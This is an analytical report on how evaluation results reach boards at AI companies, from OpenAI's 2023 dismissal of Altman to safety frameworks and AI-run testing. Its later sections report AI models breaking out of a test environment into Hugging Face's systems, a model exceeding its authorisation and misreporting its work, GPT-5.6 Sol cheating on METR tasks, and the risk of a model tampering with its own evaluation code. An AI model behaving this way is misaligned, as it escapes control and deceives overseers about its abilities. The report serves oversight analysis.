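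Musk's lawyers presented a worse version of the episode. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, they asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his opinion is reasonable if the assumption is true. If Murati did get the model reviewed, then Altman didn't release it without a review, and the remaining charge is that he misreported legal advice to a senior colleague, who caught the error before it did any harm.

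That would still have mattered to the directors, because an executive who had not asked Kwon might have released the model without a review, and the directors would probably have heard that the lawyers had approved.

### A memo by disappearing email

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the effort to remove Altman started when Sutskever came to her with some of those concerns. After he talked to the independent directors, one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots.

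The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 about what he did next. He wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

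The directors had few other ways of learning what happened inside the company. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. OpenAI's lawyer brought this up to suggest that the directors were out of touch. It also helps explain why screenshots from a single executive influenced them so much.

The evidence in the memo varied widely in quality. The directors could read the messages in screenshots for themselves, although whoever took the screenshots chose what to include. But Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has since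 said publicly that the firm did not fire Altman.

Sutskever hadn't checked the GPT-4 Turbo story either. The memo had a section on Altman lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the safety review, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He still thought secondhand information was useful as a reason to investigate further, and the memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to.

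Toner and McCauley took Sutskever's memos as confirming what they already believed about Altman, according to the New Yorker extract in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. That may have made the gaps easier to overlook. They weren't necessarily wrong, since they had already had to check what he told them about GPT-4.

### What the secrecy cost the board

When the directors dismissed Altman, they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, so employees, investors and Microsoft had to decide whether to believe the four directors without being told what they knew.

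The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. According to Hagey, the directors felt that they could not reveal how much of their evidence, including the screenshots, had come from her. When she asked them to explain themselves in front of colleagues, they couldn't answer properly without exposing her.

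More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him. As Sutskever recalled the meeting, Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. She may have been right under the nonprofit's rules, but her answer was unlikely to reassure people who were about to lose their jobs. The directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but they could not keep Altman out once the staff and the main investor opposed his dismissal.

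Secrecy had also weakened the directors' case against Altman. Without it, they could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, and asked Altman why his version differed. They would then have found either an ordinary misunderstanding or grounds for a much stronger charge. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

They did have a reason to keep quiet, because removing Altman required four of the board's six votes and only four directors were likely to support it. If Altman had learned of the plan and won over one of them, it would have failed. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and that at one point he had supported the idea.

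The directors might have avoided part of this by hiring an outside law firm to question people under a promise of confidentiality before they voted. Altman would probably have found out, but the directors would have had more evidence than a secret memo, and they could have explained the dismissal without naming Murati.

### Altman's side

Altman rejected the accusations under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, he first answered "I believe so" to a question about his honesty, then changed his answer to yes after Musk's lawyer pressed him on the hesitation. When asked about former colleagues' testimony, he repeatedly said he had not seen it. His answers denied the general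 charge but did not explain what he had heard from the legal department.

Several of the witnesses against Altman had something to gain or a grievance. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. But Sutskever wrote his memo before he had a rival company, and Murati's testimony is more believable because she also said she had wanted Altman to stay. McCauley testified that she had "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman was telling it. She was speaking from her own experience, but her testimony shows what she believed about Altman rather than what he had done.

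Sutskever seems to have changed sides because he thought dismissing Altman would do too much damage, not because he had concluded that Altman had been candid. That weakens what looks like the strongest point in Altman's favour. Days after voting to dismiss Altman, Sutskever signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return, and he later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. At the trial he said he had signed to try to save the company. In his deposition he said he hadn't been worried about losing his shares, although on his lawyer's advice he wouldn't say what they were worth. He also told OpenAI's lawyer that he hadn't since learned any facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

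The pattern also has a more charitable reading. TechCrunch describes Sutskever and Murati as having complained about Altman's conflict-averse management style. Someone who dislikes conflict may give each colleague a version of events they will be happy with and not think of it as lying. Altman's colleagues and the public have good reason to care whether this happened, but a director trying to find out if a model had passed its review would have had to check his answer either way.

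Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, also testified, but mostly about the company's direction, and she added little about what the old board had been told. She said the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

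### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Two directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversaw the work. Both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

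OpenAI announced WilmerHale's conclusions in March 2024. The law firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI's new board declared its confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

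The conclusion about product safety can be accurate, even though it seems at first to conflict with the testimony. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what they heard about safety reviews, and they could make that complaint without thinking GPT-4 was dangerous. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement could easily have concluded that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

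Outsiders couldn't check WilmerHale's findings because OpenAI published no report. According to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale never wrote one and delivered its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Altman told them he believed the directors who joined after his return had also been briefed, but a person they did not name denied this. The claim that no written report exists rests on their reporting and is consistent with everything OpenAI has released.

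Lawyers often avoid writing things down when a client expects to be sued, so this doesn't necessarily mean anyone wanted to hide the findings. But a director who joined in 2025 and wanted to know whether Altman had misled the old board could not read the evidence or even a full account of it. She would have had to rely on Altman or on colleagues' memories of a briefing.

Two years later, a New Yorker investigation again raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Both men now compete with Altman, but the memos gave readers more evidence to judge by than OpenAI's announcement had.

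### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The time limits for these claims were three and two years respectively, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal. A separate antitrust claim was still unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

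The verdict did not address whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its money, and the jury did not reach the question of whether they were true. Altman's honesty came up because Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility with testimony from his former colleagues, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes. The judge had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial was still useful for understanding the dismissal, because people testified under oath who had previously spoken through journalists or not at all.

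### A board informed by the person it is judging

Unlike Wilson's cabinet, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they struggled to get evidence they could both trust and use. The executives who knew most worked for Altman, so they shared their evidence privately. It persuaded directors who already had doubts about him, but was much less useful for persuading several hundred employees who had none. Keeping the evidence secret also made it harder to test.

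A board in this position may also be unable to tell a deceptive chief executive from a disorganised one. In both cases, statements won't match the paperwork and some incidents will go unmentioned. To find out which it has, the board must ask other people, and the chief executive may then think it has turned against him. Directors who wait until they are suspicious before asking for documents will therefore find it awkward to start.

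The directors could have avoided some of this if they had routinely received the safety panel's decisions directly. Toner would then not have had to doubt Altman openly to find out which GPT-4 features had approval. The decisions alone would not have revealed the test in India, because the panel had made no decision about it. To learn about the test, the directors would also have needed a list of every place where the model was being used, compiled by people who didn't answer to Altman. OpenAI's board now has its own safety committee, but the committee also depends on someone telling it what there is to review.

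## Who sees evaluation results inside an AI company before a release?

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model, but its members, like directors at other AI companies, depend on executives and staff for the test results. The large developers' safety frameworks include rules about who reports to whom, so outsiders can at least see how results are supposed to reach decision-makers.

Suppose again that a model does something dangerous in three of forty trials, and the tester suspects that a broken tool caused two of the failures. The table shows how her result would move through three frameworks: OpenAI's (April 2025), Anthropic's (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's (version 3.0, September 2025).

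| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees raw results | Testers; an internal advisory group can review "all other relevant materials" | Testers; no wider right stated | Testers; no wider right stated |
| Who writes the summary | Staff, with no named author | In-house experts | Staff |
| Who reviews it | The advisory group | Colleagues, and usually some outsiders | An internal governance body |
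| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board; its safety committee can delay a release | The board and a separate trust must approve certain reports | No separate step described |
| What the board receives | Briefings on major releases, and reports on request | The report, the decisions and colleagues' comments | No step described |
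| When | No deadline stated | Promptly after approval | Not stated |

Everyone after the first row mostly sees what somebody else has written about the result.

### OpenAI's route to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI tells them to use the best tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that the scores come close to what a determined attacker could achieve.

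The scores then go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. OpenAI doesn't name the report's author, which matters here because the tester's three failures in forty might fall below the threshold, and somebody has to decide whether to mention the broken tool.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, such as a study with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on whether the planned protections are good enough. A member could ask for the tester's transcripts, but has little reason to do so if the score is reassuring.

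The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for a year at a time, so a member who wants to be reappointed has some reason to agree with him.

The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group has no power to "filibuster". It is reasonable to worry that advisers could block a release just by not meeting, but the rule also lets him go ahead when they have met and objected.

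Other employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The tester could request one to check whether the report mentions her broken tool, though the summary might leave it out too.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Under the framework, the company has to write down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A director who read this explanation would know what to ask about. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

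### The Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

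According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board can then delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

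The chief executive therefore approves a release, and his own team briefs the people who might stop it. OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This could be an independent reporting line if the committee chose whom to see and met them without executives present. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee does either.

The committee gained firmer rights in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions:

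- The committee stays with the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board. He can attend the business's board meetings and receives the information on AI safety that its directors receive.
- On questions of safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission and not what shareholders would earn.

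These conditions would have helped the directors of 2023, who had no such committee. The right to halt a model that has passed its tests is also valuable, because a result like three in forty can be worrying without crossing any threshold. But Kolter is entitled only to the information that the business's directors receive, so if an executive leaves a bad run out of the directors' papers, it will be missing from his too. The committee can demand more from the executives, but that would not have uncovered a test like Microsoft's in India, which the directors didn't know to ask about.

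Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee has ever used its main power, which is to ask for a release to be delayed. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could do this but wouldn't say whether it ever had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Even a record of no delays wouldn't show outsiders whether the committee was working well. Executives might be fixing problems first because they expect a refusal, or the committee might be seeing only good news.

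OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: training and testing in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, whereas in the April 2025 framework the group reviews every release that the policy covers. The "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, but if OpenAI meant it, somebody now acts as a gatekeeper by choosing which decisions the group sees.

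### Anthropic's Risk Reports

At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer share the decision under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves releases, reviews major contracts and receives complaints that the company has broken its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can probably stand up to the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large stake in the company's success. The policy gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement between him and the chief executive.

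Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report on its public models and the riskiest of those that only its staff use. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. After approving the report, the two send it, with their decisions and the comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

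Sending the comments along is probably the best feature of this procedure. If the tester had complained that nobody reran her two doubtful trials, a director could learn of it even though the people who wrote the report disagreed with her. At most companies, her objection would go no further than the person who edits the report.

The timing is less good, because the board normally gets the results after the release decision. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, and each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. If Anthropic judges a new public model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis at release. Directors may well learn about new models in other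 ways, but the policy doesn't guarantee that they will see the results before an ordinary release.

An exception applies when Anthropic argues that a risky model adds little to the danger because competitors' models already pose it. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This gives them a vote when the case for release is most self-serving. But the two officials who approve the text can also influence how large that role appears, and a small change of emphasis could avoid the vote.

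A revision in April also gave the Trust regular briefings, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and the power to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees who doubted a summary could therefore request a review of the report, although the reviewer would usually arrive after the decision.

On paper, far more employees see the results at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to all staff with regular clearance. It would be difficult to quietly leave out the tester's three failures if she and her team were among the readers. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the responsible scaling officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company found baseless.

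Anthropic's records also show that reports of ordinary shortcomings sometimes reach its leaders. In October 2024 the company disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Its internal report on the model's abilities had mentioned these gaps, and Anthropic judged that they posed little risk. A February 2026 entry on the same page is more worrying. Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. When a score can't settle the question, the people who write the report have more influence over the answer.

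*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the British AI-policy institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports for increasing transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the definition in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): abilities at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The appropriate governance body then has to accept it. An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies, but didn't specify which would rule on a particular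 model or which would prevail if two disagreed.

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes one good safeguard. People outside the development team run separate tests for the release decision, keep the test material from the developers and give them only general findings. This makes it hard for developers to train the model to pass. The testers still work for Google, so the safeguard does more to keep the tests valid than to ensure that the results are reported accurately.

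Meta, Microsoft and xAI published briefer accounts in 2025. At Meta, a leadership team considers the remaining risk and then approves the model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Microsoft's staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards and send both assessments to the executives responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. xAI said it intended to name "risk owners" to deal with particular risks, but this does not establish who approves a release.

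METR found that nine of the twelve companies with published policies had set conditions for halting a release, but only seven had committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Of the six companies discussed here, only xAI had not made that commitment. Without it, a company's leaders could receive a misleadingly low score even if staff report results carefully.

### Twelve frameworks scored

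METR also found some form of accountability in all twelve policies. But a policy that mentions oversight may not provide much of it, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve companies in more detail. The team, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with a reason and, where there was one, a supporting quotation.

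Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The governance score covered board oversight, audit, decision-making and transparency. The median was 20 per cent, but a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75 per cent. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the study. It is also the least excusable, because a company can copy the practices of a competitor, a bank or an airline, and needs no scientific breakthrough to tell its board what the tests found.

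Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit (staff who check other departments' work). The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its responsible scaling officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

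Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe documents, so a company could come first by publishing excellent rules and ignoring them, while one that tested carefully and told its board everything would do badly if it wrote little about it. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from a framework that SaferAI researchers had themselves proposed, so companies could fairly object that they never agreed to it. Some scores are already out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The study is still useful, because a director with no written right to see test results can see them only for as long as the executives are willing.

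### Who can change the rules

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Whoever controls the framework can change how an evaluation result reaches decision-makers, or what happens once it does.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2026. Its April 2025 framework had two danger levels, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.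 With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Updating the rules at that point was sensible, since OpenAI had said in advance that it would and nobody had experience with such a model. But the people who most wanted to release Astra also had a large say in the new rules. Under the April 2025 framework, the advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive decides, though the board can reverse him. OpenAI had said in 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee would approve its framework for model launches, which would be a stronger check. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer can only propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

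OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November 2026, so it isn't clear whether the committee now has to approve it.

### Two employees' warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in September. The article also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

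The employees wrote directly to people at the top, so these warnings didn't get lost on the way up. Despite the headline, executives did answer. According to the article, they told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They set the warnings aside because of the release date. Thiokol's engineers had also reached the people in charge on the night before Challenger flew, and had also faced schedule pressure.

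According to an AI-generated summary accompanying the Straits Times article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The summary also says that OpenAI at first dismissed independent researchers' reports of security flaws.

OpenAI's later decisions suggest that the two employees had a point. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin, which helps explain why executives in a hurry might have put it off. It is easy to judge them unfairly, because they presumably receive many warnings and nobody writes articles about those that come to nothing. Better monitoring might also have failed to stop the break-in.

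Under OpenAI's published procedures, the emails would not necessarily have gone any further. The Capabilities Report gives the advisory group test results, but the employees were complaining about how the company ran the tests. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. But an executive who has decided that a warning isn't serious has no obvious duty under the framework to pass it to the Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, a formal report of this kind would have appeared in the board's next quarterly update, whatever the executives thought of it. An informal email might not have counted as a report there either.

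### GPT-6.1 Astra

Executives sometimes put safety ahead of the schedule. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This means it sometimes did things users hadn't asked for or permitted.

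Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up whenever it meets an obstacle, and never giving up, which may lead a model to ignore its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI held it back even though many users would have noticed the improvement at once. This is good evidence that an unwelcome result can get from testers to decision-makers and change the outcome.

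It came at an unusual time, though, after the Hugging Face break-in and only days after OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed two American government websites. Releasing a model that exceeded its instructions could have been very damaging then. A better test would be whether the company acts on such results when fewer people are watching.

The public also received two different summaries of the second problem. In the statement that CBS News quoted, Jain referred to "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Jain said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. Both could describe the same transcripts, perhaps of a model claiming to have done work that it hadn't. But a director might be more likely to ask for those transcripts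 after reading the second summary, because the first could be taken to describe a problem with the model's tone.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the result reached the people who made the decision. Acting outside instructions isn't one of the three dangerous abilities in the April 2025 framework, so the Capabilities Report might not have covered it. The Safeguards Report could have, because for some models it must also address the risk that a model acts against its users' wishes. The advisory group may have objected, the chief executive may have decided on his own, or the Safety and Security Committee may have used its power to delay. In the statement CBS News quoted, Jain did not say which person or body made the decision.

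## What changes when AI systems run the tests and write up the results?

The procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic describe people who test a model, write a report and send it to those above them. AI models now do a growing share of this work, sometimes including the model under test. Suppose the tester with forty trials has one model write the code that runs them, another read the transcripts and flag the dangerous ones, and a third draft the report for her manager. If she reads only the draft, she knows as little about the evidence as the director with the green square. The process March and Simon called uncertainty absorption has then happened before any person has seen a result.

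Some errors are easier to correct than others. Anyone with the scores can correct a misleading summary, and anyone with the transcripts can correct a wrong score. But if faulty code cut a trial short, the transcript is misleading too, and rereading it may not reveal the problem.

Grading errors can matter even when the grader is fairly good. Suppose three of the forty transcripts are dangerous, and the grading model catches a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 per cent of the time. On average it flags 2.4 dangerous transcripts and nearly two safe ones, and it has only a 51 per cent chance of catching all three dangerous ones. The tester can rule out the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but she can find the missed ones only by reading some of those the model passed.

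### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that staff had relied on the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company saw a risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

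Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its current training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of this kind and had found no evidence of them. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because some of the tests may have run on code the model had helped to fix. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also examined the model, which partly answers this objection.

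Anthropic also warned that teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. This seems the more likely problem, since it doesn't require a model with bad intentions. For example, if a test kept crashing on its longest tasks, the model might stop the crashes by shortening the time limit. The test would then run smoothly but produce a lower score for a dangerous ability. A hurried reviewer could easily miss one changed line among hundreds. Human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

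The company did have some evidence that didn't depend on the test code. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. None believed it could with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might already be close with sufficiently powerful ones. The sample was small and the employees had a stake in the answer, but a coding error in the test suite wouldn't have changed their experience of working with the model.

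In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for disclosing so much but argued that transparency was "not a substitute for oversight". Readers learned from the disclosure what to worry about, but they still couldn't inspect the code.

### An index rated by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that depended even more on its own models' judgement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

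Claude was at AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI did, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the levels, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

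At least 64 per cent of the work must therefore have been at AL3, just below the level that counts towards the 26 per cent. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the 26 per cent would rise to about 32 per cent. Two careful raters could easily differ by that much, because the line between close human direction and supervision is a matter of judgement.

Using separate evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 per cent of errors. Together they miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 20 per cent if they have identical blind spots. Two copies of Claude are probably somewhere in between. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures, which would be more informative than adding a third copy of Claude.

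Judgements about research automation can affect whether a company thinks its models have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed such a threshold.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

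People still choose how to count the results, and that choice can change a score more than any grading error. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single set of runs gave three very different scores.

METR was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

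GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR then had to decide what to do with the attempts in which it had detected cheating.

The way cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its 50 per cent horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than these tasks. If the four cheating attempts are excluded, the model has solved three of six, and the horizon is exactly this length.

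The last column of the table gives a line that somebody might write for a board under each rule.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Possible line in a board summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Completes nearly two weeks' work half the time |
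| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Completes nearly seven weeks' work half the time |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This shows what the model achieved within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate it, because a trick that works on a flawed test may be useless in a real job. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle figure stretches from 13 hours to more than a year.

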